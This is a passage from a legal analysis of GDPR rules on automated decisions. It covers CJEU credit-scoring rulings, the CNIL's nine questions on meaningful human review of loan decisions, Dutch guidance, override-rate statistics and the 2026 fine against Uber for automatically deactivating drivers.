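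How the ruling applies is less clear when an organisation computes and uses its own score. The Court emphasised that three parties were involved, and its concern about missing explanations is weaker if one institution holds all the information. But its broad reading of "decision" does not depend on a third party. If a Parcoursup committee followed its spreadsheet's ranking in almost every case, a candidate could argue that the ranking was the decision, whatever the law requires of the committee.

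### Who has to supply the human

Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. If the agency relies on an exception that entitles people to human intervention, someone has to provide it, and the court did not say how the agency and the lender should share that work.

The credit agency and the lender each have only part of what a reviewer needs. The agency's staff can correct an entry and recalculate the score, but they cannot grant the loan. A loan officer can lend despite a low score, but generally does not know how the agency produced it. An officer who sees only a score of 41 can compare it with the applicant's payslips, but cannot tell whether the agency counted the same debt twice. It would be sensible for the agency's staff to review and explain the score, and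 for the lender's staff to review the refusal.

The lender can also act earlier, by having its employees actually weigh the score against other evidence and depart from it when the evidence warrants it. The lender then no longer draws strongly on the score, so the agency is not taking a decision under Article 22, and the lender's own decision is a human one.

This partly supports SCHUFA's objection that it merely supplies information. An agency's legal position depends on what its customers do with the score, and the agency may have no good way to check. It can put conditions in its contracts, but it cannot tell from a contract whether a loan officer opened a file. The Court answered that the opposite rule would be worse for the applicant, because no company would be both obliged and able to explain the score that led to her being refused the loan. That is a convincing reason to make the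 agency responsible for explaining the score, but a weaker reason to make it answer for how a bank treats its customers.

### The explanation a person is owed

The CJEU ruled on credit scores again on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a person in her position may learn about the assessment.

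CK had already won once in 2019, when an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the logic of the assessment. The company had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It supplied nothing further after the judgment, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered that the company had done enough. The information CK received was also hard to believe, because it showed that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her away as a credit risk.

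An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that the company disclose the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also recommended listing scores that the company had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the disclosed information.

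The CJEU ruled instead that a person is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet that standard, because most people could not use it to understand their own case. The company must explain which of her personal data it used and how, and it may not refuse on the grounds that the system is too complicated to explain.

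The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 52. She learns that a late phone bill lowered her score by 12 points, so she would have had 64 without it. If the bill belonged to a previous tenant at her address, she now knows what to contest. She might never have found this mistake from a page of coefficients, even though it would be a more complete explanation.

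The core of the Court's reasoning is that people cannot properly comment on or challenge an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, partly because the clearest statement of one is in recital 71 and not in an article. The Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, which gives people access to information about the use of their data. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

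A simple explanation that is false can be as easy to read as one that is true. In CK's case, for example, what Dun & Bradstreet told her did not match the result. The CJEU held that if the company had used a different profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see that profile and to have the difference explained. Even then, she cannot tell from the wording alone whether an explanation is true.

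As with Parcoursup, an applicant can lose this right when a human is involved. The judgment guarantees the explanation for fully automated decisions, so a bank whose staff genuinely make the decision does not owe it on this basis.

### When the method is a trade secret

Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data deserve protection, but held that a company may not decide for itself that they outweigh the applicant's rights. The company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

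Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a national legislature may not decide in advance whether access or secrecy should prevail.

The procedure helps companies protect their models. Since a formula is not a sufficient explanation, a company can often describe which data mattered and how a change would have affected the score without revealing its whole model. If the applicant doubts the description, the authority can check it against the model in confidence. An agency answering a request like OQ's today could still ask to keep its weightings secret, but it would first have to show them to the commissioner or the court.

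## Lending: the CNIL's nine questions about the human reviewer

A lender can keep its decisions outside Article 22 if its employees really weigh the score against other evidence. In May 2026 the CNIL published its most detailed account of what this requires, in nine questions near the end of the *Recommandation concernant l'évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026). It wrote the questions with loan officers in mind, but almost nothing in them is specific to loans, and the CNIL suggests that organisations that process data in similar ways can use the document too.

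The recommendation covers consumer credit and home loans from private lenders, and the intermediaries who arrange them. It does not cover fraud checks, money-laundering checks or loan insurance. Like the CNIL's other recommendations, it is not binding, but a lender that takes a different approach must justify and document how its own measures comply with data protection law. A bank that does not use the nine questions will still need another way to show an inspector that its staff make the decisions.

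The CNIL took comments on its draft, the *Projet de référentiel concernant l'évaluation de la solvabilité* (2025), from 23 May to 18 July 2025. The twelve contributors included three banking associations, a bank, a company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, an association of agencies that rate individuals, and one private individual.

### When a lender may leave out the human

The CNIL expects a written justification whether or not a human decides. If loan officers decide with the help of a score, it recommends that the lender explain in its impact assessment why their involvement in each application is meaningful. If software decides alone, the documentation required of the lender depends on which exception it relies on.

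Article L. 312-16 of the Consumer Code will authorise automated decisions on consumer credit from 20 November 2026. An ordinance of September 2025 added the provision to bring an EU directive into French law.

The draft mentioned only the other exception, contractual necessity. Several contributors pointed to the coming law, and the CNIL added it. In the final text, the CNIL recommends documenting the "objective necessity" of automation only to lenders that rely on the contract exception. From 20 November, a consumer lender that relies on the new law will have to respect its conditions and safeguards, but the CNIL does not ask it to show that human review was impracticable.

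Many lenders combine both methods. A scoring tool may accept an application, reject it or mark it for closer examination. Suppose it accepts 6,000 applications, rejects 3,000 and passes 1,000 to loan officers. However thorough the officers are, their work makes only those 1,000 decisions human. The other 9,000 are still fully automated, and the lender needs an exception for all of them, since the CNIL applies Article 22 to acceptances as well as refusals.

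A shop salesperson who enters the customer's details does not count as a human reviewer either. Under the recommendation, an intermediary's staff may see only a message stating whether the lender has accepted the application immediately. They cannot grant the loan, and they don't see a score that they could question.

### How far the cost argument stretches

A lender that relies on contractual necessity should explain why it cannot reasonably provide "meaningful and systematic" human intervention. The CNIL gives two examples that were not in the draft: human review may be impossible within the time that applicants expect or regulations impose, or it may be an "insurmountable" economic burden.

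The cost argument depends heavily on the size of the loan. Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes and costs the lender €10. On a car loan of €8,000 that earns the lender several hundred euros, that is a normal business expense. On a €120 purchase paid in three instalments, which earns the lender €3, reviewing every application would cost more than the loans earn, and the lender could plausibly call that cost insurmountable.

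But the same lender might be able to afford to review only its refusals. If it refuses one application in ten, reviewing the refusals costs an average of €1 per application, while the nine accepted ones bring in an average of €2.70. Accepting people automatically while a human checks the refusals looks like the kind of less intrusive method that would stop the lender from relying on the contract exception. The CNIL does not discuss this possibility, and because it uses the word "systematic", a lender can argue against reviewing every application without explaining why it doesn't review some of them.

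Applicants' expectations are a weaker argument because lenders help create them. A company that advertises an answer in two minutes will attract customers who expect one. If such expectations were enough, nearly all online lending could qualify, and lenders that promised the fastest answers would have the strongest case. A regulatory deadline is different because the lender did not choose it. Speed also matters mostly to people who get the loan. Someone whom the software would refuse loses little by waiting a day for an employee to review her file.

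After 20 November, the necessity argument will matter mainly for home loans. It is hardest to make there because the sums are large and few buyers expect a mortgage within minutes.

A lender also cannot claim to have no reviewers, because someone competent has to carry out the reviews that refused applicants request. The CNIL suggests that employees could also read documents that software cannot process because the applicant has blacked out irrelevant details. These tasks are much less work than reviewing every file, but a lender that does them properly already has people who can assess an application.

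### What the lenders objected to

Most of the comments the CNIL summarised concern data and explanations. The draft had justified the assessment as a step taken at the applicant's request before a contract, but many contributors wanted to justify it by the lender's legal duty to check creditworthiness. The CNIL accepted the change. The change concerns the general legal basis that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data, and does not by itself allow software to decide alone.

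Some contributors pointed out that nobody in France has a right to credit. They argued that a broad reading of the duty to explain would threaten freedom of contract and trade secrets. They added that the exact reasons for a refusal are hard to identify because it rarely rests on one criterion. They also said that no law or judgment required lenders to disclose the score or the minimum and maximum marks for obtaining a loan.

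The point about a right to credit is true but answers little, because a bank that explains a refusal can still refuse. The CNIL replied that the Consumer Code already requires precise information in some cases, such as when a refusal results from consulting a banking file. The CNIL said it recommends the rest only as good practice, and it also cited the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on explanations.

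The final recommendation is stricter than this reply. Under the draft, lenders had to give applicants who exercised their right of access their score and the minimum and maximum marks. Under the final text, lenders must still give the score, with information that makes it understandable, but the minimum and maximum marks are now only an example of such information. A lender that read only the CNIL's reply might wrongly conclude that it could withhold the score.

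Other contributors thought that applicants would not understand an explanation that was too detailed, but that explaining too little would breach their duty of transparency. The CNIL suggested that lenders list the main variables behind a decision. This is sensible, although an applicant could not learn from the list which variables would have changed her result.

Lenders won more concessions on the data they may use. One is the permission to sort bank transactions into general categories. In the draft, the CNIL had told lenders not to use transaction descriptions to assess creditworthiness, and contributors answered that they could not recognise a maintenance payment or rental income without them. The draft also recommended disregarding a past default six months after the customer had fully repaid it. The final text allows lenders to consider the default for a reasonable period, which depends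 on its severity and the applicant's risk profile, and recommends a limit of 24 months.

This second concession leaves more for a human to judge. The CNIL wants lenders to consider the context of a default, such as whether the customer disputed it. Software can easily count a missed payment, but may not correctly interpret a letter explaining that the customer didn't pay for a washing machine because it never arrived.

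The CNIL's summary of the most important comments contains no objection to the nine questions, and their wording is the same in the draft and the final version. The lenders may have found the questions reasonable. They may also have cared more about rules that restricted their data than about non-binding questions that many of them could soon avoid by relying on the new law.

### The nine questions

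The first three questions concern the tool and whether a loan officer can understand what it produces.

1. Does the tool give its results in a clear format that the officer can work with, for example with a graph or a short text? An officer who sees only "41" or a red light can obey it or ignore it, but cannot examine it.
2. Does the tool come with documentation that helps the officer interpret its results? The CNIL suggests covering its performance, its margins of error and the kinds of cases it handles badly. Otherwise officers may trust it equally everywhere. If a score is unreliable for people with seasonal income, they need to know that before a ski instructor applies.
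3. Does the result come with data that the officer can use to assess it or set against it? Without such data, the score is the only evidence on the screen. An applicant's income before and after parental leave, for example, would show why her average for the year is low.

A lender that buys its scores may have trouble getting the documentation. The CNIL notes that an outside developer can supply it, but a scoring company that keeps its methods secret, as SCHUFA did, may be unwilling to.

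The next two questions concern the lender's procedures.

4. Does the lender check the quality of its officers' work, so that it can find and correct bias or superficial reviews? It could use fictitious applications, customer complaints or statistics on how often officers depart from the tool. Without such checks, officers can stop reviewing and nobody will notice.
5. Do written procedures set out the roles of the tool and the officer, the grounds for disregarding a result, and the ways to request more information or adapt a decision to an unusual situation? This is meant for the officer who has a doubt but does not know what she may do about it.

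The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes that situation in its draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert is about the wrong employee, but nobody has told him how to change anything in the system.

Three questions concern the officer.

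6. Does the officer have the power, independence and freedom not to follow the tool? The CNIL asks specifically whether superiors, the procedure, a badly designed interface or the threat of negative consequences could discourage her. The danger is authority that exists only on paper.
7. Does she have the competence and means to form her own opinion? She needs timely access to all relevant data, including at least what the tool used, and enough time to examine her files. The clerk with two hundred applications to get through fails here, even if his contract lets him overrule the software.
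8. Has the lender trained her to treat the tool only as an aid? She should know its limits, the conditions for departing from it, and the human tendencies both to accept such results too readily and to distrust them too much. She should also be able to assess an application without the tool. If she has never done so, she may have no independent opinion to compare with its result.

The last question is about records. The final text puts it under a repeated heading about the human officer. The CNIL's draft used a heading about how human control changes over time, which fits better.

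9. Does the lender record when the final decision followed the tool and when it departed from it, and do the combined figures confirm that human intervention is real? Without these records nobody outside can check the lender's account, and the lender itself may miss a gradual decline in attention.

The policy response *Beleidsreactie Belastingdienst* reports a concern raised by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The regulator was concerned that the Dutch tax service did not always follow an automated selection with meaningful human intervention, or had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. These are different problems for the regulator, but a person contesting a decision will struggle to tell which one occurred.

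The CNIL sets no pass mark and does not rank the questions, but they cannot all carry the same weight. The others hardly matter unless the conditions in questions 6 and 7 are met. An annual refresher course does not make up for an officer's lack of power to grant a loan, and a well-designed screen does not help someone who has ten seconds to read it.

Question 9 can also work against question 6. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to a jobseeker's profile. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the system's result.

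A lender can discourage its officers in the same way without threatening anyone. If an officer has to write a paragraph to disagree with the tool but can agree with one click, agreeing is the easier choice at the end of a long day. Requiring reasons for a sample of agreements as well would make the effort more equal. It would also produce evidence about those agreements, which the override rate does not provide.

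### The Dutch guidance and the older test

The test in WP251, the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, is much shorter. The reviewer must have authority and competence, and must consider all the relevant data. A passage quoted in Zwenne's slides on profiling (2022) applies this test to software recommendations: a decision is not based solely on automated processing if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

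The Dutch authority built on the same test. It consulted on its draft in March and April 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version, which covers people, technology, process and governance, including manageable workloads, real authority to override and monitoring of override rates. The details in the table below come from the draft.

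| Matter | WP251 | CNIL | Dutch draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewer can change the decision | Also free from pressure by superiors, procedures or the interface | Also free to disagree without punishment for a mistake |
| Competence | Required | Trained on the tool and able to work without it | Understands the tool; a team may share the necessary skills |
| Information | All relevant data | At least the data the tool used, available in time | Room to add factors and, where useful, contact the person |
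| Time | Not mentioned | Enough to examine the files | No fixed minimum, but a warning about daily quotas and targets |
| Order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reviewer can decide some cases before seeing the tool's output |
| Evidence | Extent and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment | Also a record of agreements and departures, checked as statistics | Override frequency, planted errors, complaints and objections |

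All three texts require a reviewer who can reach a different result and has the information to do so. WP251 is the easiest to satisfy formally. A lender could appoint an experienced manager with full authority and give her two hundred files a day. One can argue that nobody considers "all the relevant data" at that speed, but the CNIL and the Dutch authority ask about time directly.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pays more attention to how the reviewer thinks. People tend to judge later information against whatever they saw first, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who sees "high risk" first may read the payslips as confirmation. The authority therefore suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the output. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag to a queue of flagged ones, so that reviewers cannot assume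 everyone in it is a problem.

It is also more sceptical of reviews that come at the end. According to the draft, human involvement means less if a person only checks a finished result, although a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. In the *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority's summary of the responses, some contributors went further, arguing that an algorithm should never give the reviewer a final decision. The CNIL accepts tools that propose a decision and focuses on whether the officer can resist the proposal. Its position suits lenders, whose tools usually produce a single recommendation, but it also makes the quality checks in question 4 more important.

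The CNIL asks for more proof than the Dutch authority does in its draft, which it describes as a tool and not a checklist. In the Dutch draft, the override rate is a starting point for further investigation. The CNIL asks lenders to record when reviewers agree with the system and when they depart from it, and to consider whether the combined figures confirm that the human intervention is real. It also expects a lender without human reviewers to explain why, which is outside the scope of the Dutch draft.

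Neither authority has settled how well a reviewer must understand a complex model. Some of the Dutch respondents thought meaningful intervention was impossible if nobody could explain the data and the algorithm clearly. The Dutch authority had been more cautious in its draft, noting that new techniques may provide enough insight. The CNIL's questions suggest that an officer should at least know what data went in, where the tool tends to fail and how to assess the application herself, though she does not have to trace every calculation.

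Several Dutch respondents also worried about the reviewers. When an automated process goes wrong, it is often because of a choice managers or developers made much earlier, yet the reviewer's name is on the decision. Having a reviewer can also make the system look legitimate and make it harder to hold anyone else responsible. The CNIL's questions address this only indirectly, by placing the duties on the lender. If a lender gives an officer one minute per file, it should not be able to blame her for what she missed.

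### What an override rate of 0.2% proves

All figures in this example are invented. A lender's software recommends a result on 10,000 applications a month. The lender's officers spend an average of one minute on each, about 167 hours in total, and depart from the recommendation in 20 cases, an override rate of 0.2%.

Two very different situations could produce this rate, even though it looks damning. Here, a recommendation is wrong if a careful officer with the whole file and enough time would have decided otherwise, and we assume that all 20 overrides were correct.

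| | Accurate tool, attentive officers | Poor tool, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 500 |
| Errors that officers corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of errors corrected | 80% | 4% |
| Applicants left with a wrong result | 5 | 480 |
| Expected finds among 100 planted errors | 80 | 4 |

The lender knows the number of overrides but not the number of errors, so its statistics are the same in both columns. It can get the missing figure by planting 100 made-up applications among the real ones, each with an error that an officer ought to find, such as a debt that the tool has counted twice. The CNIL mentions fictitious applications as one form of quality control, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the method "mystery shopping".

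The result also gives a rough estimate of how often the tool is wrong:

error rate of the tool ≈ override rate ÷ share of planted errors found

If officers find 80 of the 100 planted errors, the estimate is 0.2% ÷ 0.80 = 0.25%, or 25 applications. If they find 4, it is 0.2% ÷ 0.04 = 5%, or 500 applications.

The estimate depends on how realistic the planted files are. If their errors are more obvious than real ones, officers will find too many and the tool will seem better than it is. A small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. With four finds out of 100, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, which would mean between 200 and 1,800 wrong recommendations. That range is too wide to measure the tool's accuracy, but it does show that the officers are missing most of the errors.

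The lender should also plant some files without errors. An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 errors, and only her rejection of the correct files would show that she wasn't reading them. A high override rate is therefore no better proof of careful review than a low one. It may result from careful work, a general distrust of software, or a manager telling staff to aim for 3% because 0.2% looks bad.

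Real files can provide a further check. Suppose officers assess 200 applications without seeing the tool's recommendation and reach a different conclusion from the tool on 24 of them, or 12%. If they override only 0.2% of comparable applications when they can see the recommendation, they are probably changing their minds to match it or not forming their own judgment. The comparison does not show who was right in the 24 cases, so someone would have to examine those cases more closely.

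The one-minute average also needs careful interpretation. An officer can hardly read three months of bank statements in that time, but officers could still be dividing their time sensibly. If they spent 30 seconds on each of 9,800 applications, they would have more than 25 minutes for each of the other 200, and they might review those very well. However, the CNIL recommends documenting meaningful intervention for each application, and 30 seconds is weak evidence of that for the 9,800. An inspector would learn far more from the time spent on each file than from the average.

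The total number of overrides can also hide differences between applicants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that respondents were concerned about "selective automation bias", where a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group and relies on her own judgement for another. If 19 of the 20 overrides helped existing customers and one helped a new customer, the lender should find out whether the tool makes more mistakes about existing customers or whether officers give them more attention.

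Even an excellent test result would not settle every legal question. If attentive officers agree with a score bought from another company nearly every time, that score may still play the determining role that made a credit score count as a decision in SCHUFA. A poor result is easier to interpret. A lender whose officers find only four of 100 planted errors can give them fewer files, better information and more freedom to disagree, then test them again. Until the results improve, it would be safer to treat the lender's decisions as fully automated.

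## Platform work: the €825 million fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software cut drivers off from the app through which they earned money if it suspected them of fraud or if passengers rated them too low. According to Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, which is based on the decision itself, the fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber has appealed.

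### A French complaint and a Dutch decision

The case began with drivers in France. Uber deactivated Brahim Ben Ali's account in 2019, and he gathered testimony from about 170 other drivers, according to TechRepublic's *Uber Fined $966M*. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group, helped them obtain the data Uber held about them. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, then complained to the CNIL on their behalf.

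The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates this complaint to 2020 and adds that the LDH supplemented it in 2021. PersonalData.IO's press release, *Uber sanctionnée d'une amende de 825 millions d'euros* (2026), dates it to 2019. The CNIL's date is probably right, since the CNIL received the complaint. The drivers objected to how little Uber told them, to transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that disconnected them temporarily or permanently.

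Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, when a company processes personal data across several EU countries, the authority in the country where the company has its main establishment takes the lead. Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so the CNIL could not investigate and fine the company on its own. It forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority, which opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

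The Dutch authority decided the case, but the CNIL helped carry out the checks and analyse the evidence, and later examined the draft decision. The GDPR allows the other authorities concerned to object to such a draft, and the European Data Protection Board settles any objection that the lead authority does not accept. The CNIL also kept the complainants informed, so the French drivers could deal with an authority in their own country.

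That one complaint led to three fines.

| Date of decision | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Poor information for drivers and obstacles to seeing their own data |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States without the required protection |
| 17 August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Fully automated deactivations and too little information about them |

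The authority announced each decision days or weeks after taking it, so some reports date the first to January 2024 and the last to 21 August 2026. It had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, before the drivers complained.

The smallest of the three fines is the most closely connected to the last one. In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch authority objected, among other things, that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English. Drivers could request their data through a form in the app, but it was hard to find, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. The LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) lists the data, which included when drivers were connected and disconnected, their routes, and comments about their work from customers and from Uber. A driver who suspects that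 software disconnected him needs these records to show it.

### How a driver lost the account

The Dutch authority had not published its full decision by early September 2026, according to *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance vendor Kaamel. But the main findings are public through the authority's announcement, the CNIL's statement, the Reuters report and a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website.

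Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour on the road and their ratings from passengers, and acted on both without passing cases to an employee.

| What the software detected | What happened to the account | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as a needless detour to raise the fare, or a trip accepted without the intention of completing it | Temporary deactivation | These suspensions were usually brief, and none became permanent without human review |
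| Low customer ratings | Temporary deactivation | Most suspensions are brief |
| Persistently low customer ratings | Permanent deactivation | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

Software can detect this kind of fraud only indirectly. It can record that a driver covered nine kilometres where the map suggested six, but it may have no data showing that the police had closed a bridge or that the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. Intent is harder still to detect, because the software has to infer whether a driver meant to complete a trip from a cancellation or a car that did not move. An employee could check whether the bridge was closed or telephone the driver.

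Passengers give the ratings, but a passenger who gives one star is not deciding whether the driver may keep working. Suppose a platform removes drivers whose last 100 ratings average less than 4.6 out of 5. One driver has 88 fives and 12 ones, an average of 4.52, so the software removes him. Six of the ones came in a week when the app sent him to the wrong side of a railway station. Without those six, he would average 4.74 and keep his account. The passengers rated their journeys honestly and the software calculated correctly, but nobody asked why the ratings were low.

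The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. The summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* places this breach under Article 13 of the GDPR, which lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them. Kaamel cites a report by the legal news service MLex that Uber's reasons for deactivating accounts gave too little detail for drivers to understand or challenge them. A driver told only that his account is inactive cannot know that he should write about the railway station.

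### Whether a short suspension is serious enough

The authorities found a significant effect because drivers lost income. The CNIL explains that a driver with a blocked account can no longer take rides and earn from them. The effect is hard to dispute when deactivation is permanent, because it ends a source of income. If deactivation also ends the driver's contract with Uber, it has a legal effect, which is enough by itself.

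Temporary deactivation is harder to classify. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court, in a case other drivers brought against Uber, held that an automatic temporary block had no lasting effect and therefore fell below the threshold. The Dutch authority reached the opposite conclusion five years later. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines partly support both conclusions, because a prolonged effect is one sign of significance, but how far the decision affects a person's circumstances also matters.

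How serious a block is depends partly on its length. Suppose a driver clears €120 a day and pays €250 a week for his car. A two-hour block on a quiet morning might cost him €25, which is annoying but much less serious than being refused a loan. A five-day block costs him €600, and he still owes the €250. Uber said suspensions were "usually brief", but we can't tell from that how many lasted for days.

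The software also imposed the block before anyone knew how long it would last. If a suspension ends only when an employee reviews the file, its length depends on the backlog, so a company can't safely treat it as trivial when it begins. A platform would have a better argument if it lifted every automatic block after, say, an hour unless an employee had decided to extend it.

Some drivers could have earned money through other apps in the meantime. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, states that driving income depended entirely on an active account, but the Board's summary refers only to income "via Uber". The difference probably does not affect the result, because an automatic refusal of credit can fall under the ban even though the applicant can usually try another bank.

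### What Uber disputes

Uber has said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. Neither point contradicts the finding that software alone imposed the suspensions. The appeal on these cases may therefore depend on whether the suspensions had a significant effect, or on whether one of Article 22's exceptions applied. Kaamel notes that the authority's announcement does not mention whether Uber relied on an exception.

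The authority found that software sometimes decided to permanently deactivate drivers' accounts for low ratings, and Uber maintains that this never happened. Internal records should be able to settle this by showing whether the system closed an account before any employee opened the file. If an employee opened the file first, the court would still have to consider whether that person approved the deactivation without examining it.

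IO+ expects the appeal to provide guidance on what separates a human decision from a rubber stamp. The appeal can do so only if Uber first persuades the court that employees were involved. The CNIL describes the finding as a "complete absence" of human intervention, and on that finding there was no reviewer whose authority, information or time needed assessing. The fine adds little to the criteria for meaningful human intervention, although it shows that having no reviewer can be expensive.

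Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and about 120,000 drivers worked for it there around that time, according to the Dutch authority's announcement of its first fine from this complaint, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. The 126 were roughly one driver in 950, and the latest fine comes to more than €6.5 million for each of them, which does sound absurd.

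But 126 is the wrong number for that calculation, because it covers only one year of the period from 2018 to 2022 and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The trade publication PPC Land points out that the authority has not published its own count. A small total would be a good argument for a lower fine, but it would not make the decisions lawful, because Article 22 protects each person individually.

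In *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, Vimal (2026) reports Uber's remaining argument, which is that the case concerns "historic policies" and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The Board's summary confirms that Uber has stopped the violations. This protects current drivers but doesn't help a driver who lost his account in 2019.

### Passengers, and the case for acting fast

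Passengers also have an interest in these decisions. Daring Fireball's *Dutch Regulator Fines Uber $1 Billion Suspending Dishonest Drivers* (2026), a post on an American technology blog, argues that the regulator forgot them. Some drivers accept a ride from Uber, take a better offer from a competitor and never collect the first passenger. The post argues that acting against these drivers is one of the best things about Uber compared with taxis.

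As PPC Land explains, the GDPR does not prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers, so the blog's conclusion that the EU forbids Uber to monitor drivers for such scams is wrong. Uber could have used the same signals to send suspicious cases to an employee, who could then have deactivated the dishonest drivers.

A stronger version of the argument is that delay does harm, because a dishonest driver can strand more passengers while a case waits for an employee. For most fraud that harm is modest, since Uber can refund an inflated fare. A wait would be much harder to accept if the system had received a report that a driver was drunk. An automatic block followed by a human decision within minutes seems sensible then, and a platform could argue that its contract with the driver makes the block necessary. Nothing published about the Uber decision settles whether that argument would succeed, because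 the case was about detours, cancellations and ratings.

The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that a human must remain available to step in when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. This is review on request, but Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A platform that followed the law firm's summary and only added an appeals desk could repeat the breach for which Uber was fined.

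### The calculation and the appeal

The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, which it put at about €44.5 billion, and calculated it using guidelines that European data protection authorities share. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for breaches of this kind, which for Uber is about €1.78 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. The public summaries do not show how much of it is for the automated decisions and how much is for the missing information. The detailed calculation is in the unpublished decision.

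Uber had ended the practices by 2022, but the calculation uses its turnover in the year before the decision. A growing company can therefore face a larger fine because the investigation took longer. This gives it a reason not to drag out a case, though it may feel unfair to a company that corrected the problem early.

Uber's appeal was pending on 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board noted in its published summary that there was no final judicial decision. Uber is also contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. A Luxembourg court, for example, sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. The amount Uber eventually pays could therefore differ considerably from the €825 million the authority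 imposed.

### Drivers who went to court themselves

Other drivers went directly to court in Amsterdam, where they sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain. They relied partly on their right to see their data and to learn the logic behind automated decisions.

The first judgments, in March 2021, were mixed. Ola's software deducted money from drivers when it classified a ride as invalid. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021), the Amsterdam District Court held that these deductions significantly affected drivers because they changed what Ola owed them under their agreement. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision so that drivers could check whether it was correct. In the Uber deactivation case, however, the court accepted that employees had reviewed the decisions to permanently deactivate drivers for fraud.

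On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human reviews more closely. It rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence, finding that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. It also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. In the Ola case, the court was not satisfied that the company had shown enough human involvement.

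These rulings are more useful than the 2026 fine to anyone designing a review. In the Uber ruling, the company could show that people were involved, but the court still treated the decisions as automated. The Ola ruling gives companies a practical reason to keep the kind of records that the CNIL recommends to lenders.

The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The case concerned two drivers, one in Britain and one in Portugal.

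### Foodinho: automation without the safeguards

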